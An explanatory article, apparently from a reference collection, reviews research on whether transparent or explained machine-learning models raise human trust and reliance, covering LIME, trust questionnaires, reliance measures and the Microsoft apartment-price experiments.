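# Trust in interpretable models: why making a model transparent may not change how much people trust it

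## The claim that people trust models they can understand

In machine learning, a model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. A programmer may need this to find out why a model fails, and a legislator may want it as assurance that software used in sentencing ignores race. Another common reason for wanting interpretability is the expectation that people will trust a model they can understand and use a model they trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) calls the link from explanation to trust a "commonly held assumption".

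Experimenters can show two groups the same predictions, let only one group see how the model works, and test whether that group trusts the model more. Most such experiments have found little or no difference in how closely the two groups follow the model, although in some studies the group that saw the workings reported more trust.

### A model small enough to read

A predictive model takes known facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown. The known facts are the model's features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model of apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York that has only two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

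price = ($350,000 × bathrooms) + ($1,000 × square feet) − $260,000

The $350,000 and the $1,000 are the model's weights. A weight is how much the prediction changes when its feature goes up by one unit and the other feature stays the same. The $260,000 is a constant, which the researchers described to participants as an "adjustment factor". For a 540-square-foot studio with one bathroom, the model adds $350,000 for the bathroom and $540,000 for the floor area, subtracts the $260,000 constant, and predicts a price of $630,000.

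The researchers calculated the weights by running a linear regression on sales from 2013 to 2015, which finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the recorded prices. They then rounded the weights to make them easier to read. The model explains 82% of the variance in prices, which is good but leaves room for large errors. For example, two studios in the data each had 540 square feet and one bathroom, so the model predicted $630,000 for both, but one sold for $455,000 and the other for $795,000. A person can therefore know exactly how the model works and still be unable to tell from the formula alone how much to trust its predictions.

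Whoever presents the model decides how much of it people see. The model is transparent, or clear, if people can see its weights, and a black box if they see only its inputs and output. Engineers also use "black box" for models too complicated for anyone to follow even with all the weights displayed, such as large neural networks. But even the two-feature model is a black box to someone who sees only the apartment and the $630,000 prediction.

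### Two routes to interpretability

One way to make a model interpretable is to keep it simple, as with a scoring system that a person can memorize or a short decision tree, which leads to an answer through a series of questions. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a close relative of linear regression, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. The strictest test for a simple model is simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. Experimenters treat simulatability as a matter of degree and measure how well people can predict the model's output.

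A model's size affects its transparency more than its type does. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many features, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Weights can also mislead people who read them correctly. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

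The other approach is to leave a complex model as it is and add an explanation afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. An explanation here means any information, accurate or not, that comes with a prediction and is about why the model made it.

A widely used method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the work of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Suppose a black box sorts documents by topic, and someone wants to know why it put a particular document where it did. LIME makes many altered copies of the document, each with some of the words missing, and runs the black box on every copy. It then fits a small linear model, limited to a fixed number of words, that imitates the black box's outputs on those copies. Copies that resemble the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

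L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f on cases near the one in question, π sets what counts as near, and Ω measures how complex g is. The weights of g are the explanation, and a bar chart can display them. In one illustration a model predicts that a patient has flu. The chart shows sneezing and headache counting toward the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. All of this concerns the black box's behavior around one patient, and a symptom that matters here may not matter for the next.

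*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, another method that gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. Lundberg and Lee defined a class of such methods and proved that only one solution in it has a set of properties they considered desirable.

Explanations can also take the form of sentences. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a separate model, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The words may be plausible without being a faithful account of how the system chose. The same doubt applies when large language models write out steps of reasoning before an answer. Atf and Lewis cite work by Turpin which found that these steps may not represent the actual reasons for the answer. The weights displayed in the apartment model are the model itself, whereas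 a chart or a written rationale is a separate description that can be false.

### How the claim took hold

In the 1970s, researchers were already working on programs that could explain their conclusions. Those programs reasoned in explicit logical steps, so a trace of the steps could form the basis of an explanation. The machine-learning models that replaced them worked better but did not produce such a trace. By 1998, judging from Lipton's citations, at least one paper had proposed interpretability as a means to trust. The best-known modern statement of the idea is the LIME paper of February 2016.

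Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned that people who do not trust a model or a prediction "will not use it". They distinguished between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. They held that both kinds of trust depend on how much a person understands the model's behavior. They reasoned that people usually know something about the subject already, so a doctor who can see which symptoms led to a prediction can check them against medical knowledge and accept or reject the prediction.

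By that reasoning, understanding a model can lower trust in it as well as raise it. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier told newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on data not used in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who saw that explanation would have good reason to trust the classifier less than its accuracy suggested.

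Four months later Lipton objected that the literature had left "trust" undefined. If trust is confidence that a model will perform well, then people should trust a sufficiently accurate model, and interpretability "would serve no purpose". Trust might instead be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, even if understanding it has no practical use. It might be confidence that the model will do well at the real task when that differs from the training task. For example, a person could trust a crime-forecasting model to make accurate predictions but not to account for racial bias in its data. Or trust might be a willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters where the model errs. Handing over control to a model that errs only where people also err should not make the expected results worse, but a model that errs where people would have been right needs supervision. Evidence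 about one of these kinds of trust does not settle the others. Lipton also worried that developers might give up accuracy to win doctors' trust with transparent models, making health care worse than it could be.

The claim nonetheless became the basis of a large research program. On August 10, 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, published a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It set the goal of enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and cited LIME as an example of a promising direction. Its typical user was an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from an algorithm and needs to know why. The program ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

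Appropriate trust matches the quality of the system, so a good explanation of a bad system should reduce trust. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesized that good explanations give users a good mental model, or understanding, of the AI system, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and good performance. They also proposed ways to measure each part. The program's managers planned to test the hypothesis too. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes planned experiments in which people would do the same task with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and with a conventional system for comparison.

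At least one recent official text makes the claim without that qualification. India's government made "Understandable by Design" one of the seven principles in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). In a summary also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines* (February 15, 2026), the government's Press Information Bureau wrote that understandability is "fundamental to building trust" and that without trust the benefits of AI "will not be realised at scale".

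Other regulators want interpretability for reasons that do not depend on trust. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, regards interpretability as a condition of complying with data-protection law. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) calls interpretability and explainability a "sine qua non".

### The argument in four premises

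The argument from interpretability to better decisions has four premises:

1. People understand a model better when they can see how it works or have an explanation of its predictions.
2. People trust a model more when they understand it better.
3. People make more use of a model when they trust it more.
4. People make better decisions when they make more use of the model.

The argument needs all four premises, and an experiment may test only one or two of them. If a researcher shows people a model's weights and finds that they follow the model no more closely, the researcher has evidence that at least one of the first three premises is false, but can't tell which.

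The premises also don't specify who the people are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention a regulator who wants to know why a particular person was denied a loan, a data scientist debugging a model, and a manager using a model to make a business decision. Each may need something different. Ribeiro and colleagues expected machine-learning practitioners to understand a small Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another. They expected laypeople to prefer a short list of weighted features.

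The most useful explanation for a developer may be one that gives them a reason to distrust the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients had in fact died less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less treatment. A developer who could read the model might have caught this beforehand.

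Most experiments on trust test laypeople, who have no professional training in the task and no responsibility for the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited theirs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They explained that laypeople are a large group among those who might use machine-learning models or be affected by them, and that many people are familiar with apartment prices because they have considered buying a home. They acknowledged that data scientists, or experts in fields such as medicine, might respond differently.

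## How experiments measure trust

### An attitude and a behavior

AI researchers most often use the definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See of how people work with automated equipment. The review defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Someone who could check every prediction without effort, or who lost nothing when a prediction was wrong, would not need to trust a model in this sense.

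Reliance is what a person does with the machine, such as leaving the autopilot on or submitting a model's price as their own estimate. Lee and See separated it from trust using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. A home buyer might believe that a price model is usually close, come to trust it, decide to use its next prediction, and then do so. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever their level of trust.

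People can also trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills, however, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Whether trust is warranted depends on how trustworthy the system is, which is a fact about the system and not the person.

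Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing what they do. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. They argue that a study recording only reliance has not really measured trust. By that standard, an experiment that checks how closely people follow a transparent model gives only indirect evidence about whether transparency changes trust.

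### The main questionnaires

The questionnaire that AI researchers use most comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues wrote for the US Air Force in 1998 and published as a journal article in 2000. The questionnaire has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system." Many researchers reverse the ratings of the five distrust statements, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average all 12 ratings to get a single trust score.

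Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, also from 2000, is about systems that give advice. It has five groups of five statements:

- perceived reliability ("The system performs reliably");
- perceived technical competence ("The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions");
- perceived understandability ("It is easy to follow what the system does");
- faith, for example believing the system over oneself when uncertain;
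- personal attachment ("I like using the system for decision making").

The metrics that Hoffman and colleagues proposed for explainable AI include a shorter trust scale, adapted mostly from older questionnaires. People rate their agreement on a five-point scale with statements such as "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" and "I am wary of the [tool]." Hoffman and colleagues asserted that the scale was reliable because its items resembled items from scales other researchers had tested. They also recommended asking about trust repeatedly during a task because it can change with experience, whereas most researchers ask only at the end.

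Some of these items cause a problem for experiments on interpretability because they can measure understanding instead of trust. The argument from interpretability to trust treats the two as separate steps. A person who has seen a model's weights may agree that its outputs are predictable, or that it is easy to follow, simply because they understand it better. Their trust score then goes up even if they are no more willing to depend on the model. Other items can lower the score of someone who is just as willing to depend on the model as before. One statement in the scale for explainable AI includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Anyone who understands the apartment-price model should disagree, because it gives the same price to studios that sold for very different amounts.

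### One scale or two?

The Jian scale has been tested more than most. Jian and colleagues first asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which words have to do with trust. They then had 120 people rate how closely each of 96 words was related either to trust or to distrust. The average ratings for trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations between −.95 and −.96 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The researchers concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension. In a further study, people rated how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers grouped the words into clusters, on which they based the scale's 12 items.

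These correlations describe the meanings of words, since no one in these studies rated a machine. They show that a word like "honesty" is about as strongly associated with trust as it is opposed to distrust, but not that a person who trusts a particular machine has no distrust of it. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalog of questionnaires, add in *Trust in Automation* (2025) that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

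Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, one performing well and the other badly, and filled out the scale after each. The bad chatbot gave wrong answers, such as saying that the sky is brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Participants' scores clearly differed between the good and bad systems. On the trust items, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 out of 7 and the bad one 2.00.

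The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for the underlying qualities, or factors, that would explain why people's answers to some items rise and fall together. If trust and distrust were one dimension, one factor would be enough. It fitted the answers poorly, and two factors, one for the trust items and one for the distrust items, fitted better:

| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
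|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI (higher is better) | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

Even the two-factor model missed one of the three targets. People's trust and distrust scores had a correlation of about −.70, which is strong but well short of the −.95 that Jian and colleagues had found for words. Positive feelings also correlated more strongly with trust (.41) than with distrust (−.17).

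Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against a combined score, which can hide differences between people. For example, a person who gives every item a 2 has little trust in the system and little distrust of it, perhaps because they hardly know it. With the distrust items reversed, their combined score is 3.7. A person who gives every item a 6 has a lot of both, as someone might who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. Their combined score is 4.3. Both scores are close to the middle of the scale, so a researcher who saw only the scores would think the two people had much the same opinion.

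The two factors might still result from the wording. All the distrust items are negative statements, which people sometimes misread or skip over. This can make those items group together even if they measure the same thing as the rest. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think theory supports keeping trust and distrust separate.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original form of the scale skews toward positive ratings. This is a problem when researchers interpret a score of 5 out of 7 as high trust, but less of a problem when they compare two groups who answered the same items. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, judged the scale valid and reliable after two studies with 270 participants each. They too found two factors, but averaged all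 12 items into one score. They also developed a three-item version for measuring trust often without interrupting the task.

McGrath and colleagues had participants read a description of an AI system, rate their trust in it, and say whether they would follow its recommendations. In the first study, a statistical model that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variance in these intentions. But the intentions were self-reported, and the study did not observe whether people actually followed recommendations. Half of the participants had read about a system that performed well and half about one that performed badly, so large differences in both trust and intention were to be expected. An experiment on interpretability gives everyone the same predictions, so differences in trust are likely to be smaller and harder to relate to other measures.

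### Formulas for reliance

When the model's prediction is a number, researchers can measure reliance as a distance. Let m be the model's prediction, u₁ the person's estimate before seeing it, and u₂ their final estimate. The simplest measure is deviation:

deviation = |m − u₂|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its direction. A small deviation means the person's final estimate was close to the model's prediction. Researchers don't need a first estimate to calculate the deviation, so they can show people the model's prediction right away.

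Weight of advice measures how far the person moved:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

The weight of advice is 0 if the person keeps their first estimate, 1 if they adopt the model's prediction, and 0.5 if they go halfway. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added it to one of their apartment experiments because people with the same deviation may have moved toward the model's prediction by different amounts. Suppose a model predicts a price of $1.4 million and two people both give a final estimate of $1.2 million. One started at $1.0 million and moved halfway toward the prediction, and the other started at $1.2 million and did not move. Both have a deviation of $0.2 million, but their weights of advice are 0.5 and 0. The table adds three cases with the same prediction of $1.4 million.

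| First estimate | Final estimate | Deviation | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $0.2 million | 0.5 |
| $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $0.2 million | 0 |
| $1.4 million | $1.4 million | $0 | undefined |
| $1.39 million | $1.42 million | $0.02 million | 3 |
| $1.0 million | $0.8 million | $0.6 million | 0.5 |

If the first estimate equals the model's prediction, the bottom of the fraction is zero and weight of advice has no value. A person who already agrees with the advice can't show whether they would have followed it. Researchers have to leave such cases out, so an average weight of advice describes only the cases in which people and the model disagreed at the start. When the first estimate is close but not equal to the prediction, a trivial adjustment can produce a very large value, as in the row with a weight of 3. Weight of advice also doesn't distinguish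 moving toward the prediction from moving away from it. The person in the last row moved away, from $1.0 million to $0.8 million, and has the same weight of 0.5 as someone who moved halfway toward it.

Many tasks have no numbers to move between, because the person has to choose between answers such as "approve" and "reject." Researchers then count decisions:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI / all decisions

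switch rate = decisions changed to match the AI / decisions in which the person first disagreed with the AI

Agreement rate is the counterpart of deviation, and researchers can calculate it from final decisions alone. Switch rate is the counterpart of weight of advice and requires a first answer. Like weight of advice, it is undefined for someone whose first answers all matched the AI's.

Imagine two people who each make 15 decisions. One gives the same first answer as the AI in 12 cases and never changes an answer. The other gives the same first answer in only 6 cases and switches in 6 of the remaining 9. Both end up with 12 matching decisions out of 15, an agreement rate of 80%, but their switch rates are 0% and 67%. As long as people keep the answers that the AI confirms, the measures fit together like this:

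agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

The match rate here is the share of cases in which the person's first answer was the same as the AI's.

Researchers can also let people choose whether to use the model at all:

adoption rate = people who choose to use the model / people offered the choice

Asking people whether they would use a model at all is closest to the decision that a hospital or a bank faces when it considers buying a system. Each person usually makes this choice only once, so it yields much less information per participant than a series of estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people resisted leaving decisions entirely to an algorithm but could accept one if they were able to review and change its predictions. A person who turns a model down may therefore be objecting to the loss of control rather than to the quality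 of its predictions.

### What else can look like trust

Prior agreement is the easiest of these causes to mistake for trust. If a person and the AI are both usually right, many of their answers will match even if the person never sees the AI's suggestions. Deviation and agreement rate count all these matches as reliance. Weight of advice and switch rate remove most of this effect because they measure changes from the person's first answer.

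Measures of reliance can't remove the effect of self-confidence. Someone who knows the local property market may think highly of a price model but keep their own estimate because they trust their own judgment more. Someone who doesn't know what apartments cost may adopt the prediction of a model they consider mediocre. In both cases, reliance depends on how people compare the model with themselves, whereas a trust questionnaire measures only their opinion of the model.

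Effort can raise or lower measured trust, depending on whether people see the AI's suggestion before or after they answer. If the suggestion is on the screen from the start, accepting it takes the least effort, which raises the agreement rate. When people have to answer first, the easiest choice is to keep that answer, which lowers the switch rate. An explanation can add effort because it takes time to read.

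Anchoring is people's tendency to move their estimates toward a number they have just seen, even when they have no good reason to use it. It reduces deviation from the model's estimates without increasing trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected anchoring when people who saw the model's inflated price for an unusual apartment guessed higher than people who had no model. Asking people for an estimate before they see the model's gives them a number of their own to rely on, but the model's number can still influence their final estimate, and the weight of advice will include that influence.

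Random assignment protects an experiment against some of these problems. If chance decides who sees the transparent model, the two groups should start out with about the same knowledge and self-confidence, so a difference in reliance must come from how the experimenters presented the model. But that difference may not come from trust. Displaying the weights could also change reliance by changing how hard people work, how sure they are of their own estimates, or what they notice about the apartment.

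### Reported trust and reliance in the same people

Researchers have found weak links between reported trust and reliance in some studies and none in others. The most useful recent comparison is *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), which measured both in the same people and also varied explanations and the order of events.

Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw data on 15 second-year students, including grades, family background and tuition debt, and decided whether each one was on track to graduate or in danger of dropping out. The data came from real students in Portugal, so the researchers knew what had happened to them. An AI system predicted each student's outcome, and the participant made the final decision.

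Spillner and colleagues simulated the AI, fixing its answers in advance so that 11 of the 15 were right, an accuracy of 73%. They wanted it to be about as good as the people using it, who had scored 70% in a small preliminary test. Real models could reach more than 95% accuracy on these data, which would have made it sensible to accept almost all of the AI's answers. Participants did not find out during the task whether their decisions were correct.

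The researchers recruited 300 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 298 completed the study, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups saw the AI's prediction immediately. The other two had to submit a first decision, then saw the prediction and could change their minds. In each pair, one group saw only the prediction and the other also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that most favored the prediction and highlighted them in red or green. Afterwards everyone filled out a version of the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire on a five-point scale. This version left out the items on understandability, so understanding the AI better could not raise the score through those items.

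Average reported trust was 3.22, slightly above the neutral midpoint. The participants' final decisions matched the AI's in 73.3% of cases. Those who decided before seeing the AI's decision switched in 34.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

The average agreement rate alone does not show whether participants relied on the AI. A person who ignored the AI and got every student right would still have agreed with it in the 11 cases where it was right, or 73.3% of the time. The participants were less accurate than that, since those who decided first were right only 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, but the average agreement rate does not show this difference.

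People who reported more trust did rely on the AI more, but only slightly:

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust and agreement rate | .25 | .14 to .35 |
| Reported trust and switch rate | .25 | .09 to .39 |
| Agreement rate and switch rate | .70 | .60 to .77 |

The switch rate is available only for the 146 people who decided first. A correlation of .25 means that differences in reported trust account for about 6% of the variance in reliance (.25 squared). Researchers usually want two measures of the same thing to correlate above .70, and sometimes accept .50. Spillner and colleagues concluded that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct.

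The contrast between .25 and .70 is probably somewhat exaggerated. Agreement rate and switch rate are calculated from the same decisions, and each switch raises both, so they would be correlated even if they had nothing to do with trust. A rate based on 15 decisions also varies a lot by chance, and the switch rate varies even more because it uses only the cases where a person and the AI disagreed. This variation pulls correlations toward zero, so the true correlation between reported trust and reliance may be stronger than .25. It would have to be much stronger for a questionnaire to replace a measure of behavior.

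People who said they knew enough about universities to do the task reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more. Spillner and colleagues suggest they trusted the AI because its predictions and explanations confirmed their own reasoning.

Explanations had no significant overall effect on reported trust, and no significant effect on the agreement rate. What they did to reported trust depended on when people decided:

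| Average reported trust (1 to 5) | Saw the AI's prediction immediately | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Trust was 0.14 higher with explanations among people who decided first, and 0.16 lower among people who saw the prediction immediately. The gap between those two differences (the interaction) was statistically significant, but neither difference alone is clearly different from zero. Their margins of error, estimated from the reported averages and spreads, are about ±0.19 and ±0.21. The study is therefore better evidence that the effect of an explanation can depend on the procedure than that explanations raise trust whenever people decide first. That may be one reason why studies of explanations and trust disagree, since some researchers ask for a first decision and others don't.

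Asking people to make a first decision also led them to accept more of the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers had not expected this, and an earlier study had found that the same procedure reduces overreliance. If participants had only wanted to save effort, they would have kept their first answers.

The participants had little at stake, since they received £3 whatever they decided and no student's future depended on their decisions. Under Lee and See's definition, trust requires vulnerability, and reported trust and reliance may be more closely connected when mistakes have consequences. The explanations also came from fixed rules and could not reveal any systematic weakness in the AI, because it had none.

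The argument that interpretability leads to better decisions assumes that people use a model more when they trust it more. The weak correlation in Spillner and colleagues' results is compatible with that assumption but suggests that the effect, if there is one, is small. With a correlation this weak, it is unsurprising when an experiment finds a change in one measure but not the other. In the first apartment experiment, for instance, people who saw the clear two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature black box, but followed them no more closely.

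### No standard set of measures

Researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review that counted 30 questionnaires on trust in technology, as well as many single questions, each written for one study. Even researchers who choose an established questionnaire often alter it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording, for example from "the system" to "the artificial intelligence," and that few check whether the altered version still works.

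Measures of behavior also vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, 8 reported underreliance, 8 reported agreement rate and 8 reported switch rate. Only one used weight of advice. Twenty also asked people for subjective ratings, most often of their confidence. The review left out studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, so these counts do not represent the whole field.

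The same name can also stand for different quantities. Spillner and colleagues define overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accept. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that counts only cases where a person was right at first and changed to a wrong answer because of the AI. Someone who makes a mistake, sees the AI make the same mistake and keeps their answer has over-relied by Spillner and colleagues' definition but not by that formula. The review's appendix also inverts the fraction for weight of advice, putting the distance between the first estimate and the advice in the numerator. A person who moved halfway toward the advice would then score 2 instead of 0.5.

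In 20 of the 22 experiments, at least some participants made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers need that first decision to calculate a switch rate, but many real systems show their recommendation immediately. Results from these experiments may not apply to such systems, because Spillner and colleagues found that whether people decide before or after seeing the advice can change both reported trust and overreliance.

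Most of the measures are also designed for an AI that gives a single right or wrong answer, which the person accepts or rejects. They suit a prediction about a student or a loan, but not a letter drafted by a language model, where a person may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and delete the rest. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have hardly begun to work out how to measure reliance in such cases.

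## The apartment-price experiments: a transparent model against a black box

The two-feature model of apartment prices comes from four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and four colleagues at Microsoft Research in New York. They recruited 3,800 people in total. Before each experiment they publicly registered their hypotheses, so they could not adjust them later to fit the results. They first posted their results in 2018 and published the final version in 2021.

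At the time, computer scientists had proposed many interpretable models but had rarely checked what people did with them. Most existing user studies tested a single tool, and one had only 47 participants, all students. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted to test three common beliefs about interpretable models: that people understand them better, follow their predictions more closely when doing so would help, and are better at noticing their mistakes. They reasoned that because nobody can adjust a model's interpretability directly, an experimenter has to change something about the model or its display, such as the number of features, and measure how people's behavior changes.

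### One set of predictions, four displays

Participants saw eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. They estimated its sale price with the help of a model, which used two of these features for half of the participants and all eight for the other half. Within each half, participants were randomly assigned to see either the model's weights or a black box, making four groups in a 2 × 2 design. In the first two experiments, a further group priced the apartments without a model.

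The researchers made the two-feature and eight-feature models show the same prices, because people might otherwise have followed one more closely just because it was more accurate. They gave the eight-feature model the same constant, and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, as the two-feature model, and calculated only the other six weights from the sales data. They then rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments for which the rounded predictions matched. For one apartment, the two-feature model gives $1,015,000 and the eight-feature model gives $957,560, so everyone saw a prediction of $1 million. Any difference in how closely the groups followed the predictions therefore had to come from the display.

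People with the two-feature model could see all eight facts, so they had information that their model did not use. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem. A model may predict very well how often people go to the movies, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should disregard its prediction for that person. Doctors who use a sleep apnea score based on five yes-or-no items are in a similar position, since they can also interview the patient and read the medical records.

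In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate, and then saw the true price. The researchers chose apartments that represented the model's usual range of errors, from about $500,000 too low to about $300,000 too high. All four groups could therefore judge the model by its results before the test began, whether or not they could see how it worked.

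The test had twelve new apartments and no true prices. For each apartment, participants went through three steps:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw the model's prediction and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that it was right.
3. They gave their own estimate of the sale price.

The distance between the guess in step 1 and the model's prediction is the simulation error, which measures simulatability. The estimate in step 3 gives the deviation.

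### Two apartments that the model overprices

The first ten test apartments were ordinary. The researchers chose the last two to see whether people would notice a large mistake. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overprices a small apartment with several of them.

Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The eight-feature model's prediction was about $90,000 lower, which was still far too high, so people with different models saw different predictions.

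The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models' predictions rounded to $1.5 million. The two-feature model would have predicted $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. Apartment 12 had no true price, but the researchers were confident that $1.5 million was far too high, so they counted a larger deviation from the prediction as a better correction.

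The researchers always showed these two apartments last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. They privately expected the clear models to help, but did not commit in advance to a prediction about which group would do better on these apartments. A person who understands the model might see why it goes wrong, but might also follow it more closely because they understand it.

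### Experiment 1: better understanding, same reliance

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. It mainly compared the clear two-feature model with the eight-feature black box. The researchers predicted that people would find the clear two-feature model easiest to simulate and would deviate from it less than from the eight-feature black box. The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments.

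| Display | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error compared with the true price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As predicted, people who saw the clear two-feature model had much smaller simulation errors than the other groups (t = −12.06, p < .001). The t statistic is the difference between groups divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the difference is. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the display had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

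The prediction about deviation was wrong. People understood the clear two-feature model better than the eight-feature black box, but they did not rely on it more. They deviated from the clear model's price estimates by $155,000 on average and from the black box's by $151,000, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .5).

Participants would have predicted prices more accurately if they had relied on the model more. Its average error on these ten apartments was roughly $170,000, judging from the true prices the researchers list. People without a model were off by $331,000 and people with one by about $235,000, so having a model gave them around 60% of the improvement they would have gotten by copying its predictions. That share was almost the same whether people saw the clear two-feature model or either black box.

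Showing the weights also did not always improve understanding. People who saw all eight weights had a larger simulation error than people who saw the same model as a black box. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported this difference as significant (p = .002), but warned that they had not planned the comparison and that the result could be due to chance. Visible weights helped people simulate the model when it had few features. A person can work out $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot in their head, but few could do the same with eight weights.

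On apartment 12, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to the model's inflated $1.5 million prediction than people who saw a black box (p = .003), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. All four groups that saw a model partly corrected the mistake, with average estimates between $1.25 million and $1.48 million, but people with no model gave even lower estimates. The researchers suspected that people had anchored on the model's prediction.

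For apartment 11, people did best without a model. The four groups deviated from the model by similar amounts (p = .379), but people who saw a clear model ended up further from the true price than people who saw a black box (p < .001). Both can be true because deviation measures the size of the difference, not its direction. Someone who guesses $200,000 above the model's inflated price has the same deviation as someone who guesses $200,000 below it, but only the lower guess corrects for the model's error.

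Since the unusual apartments came last, tiredness might have made people careless. The researchers checked this and found that simulation errors became smaller over the course of the test, which does not suggest fatigue.

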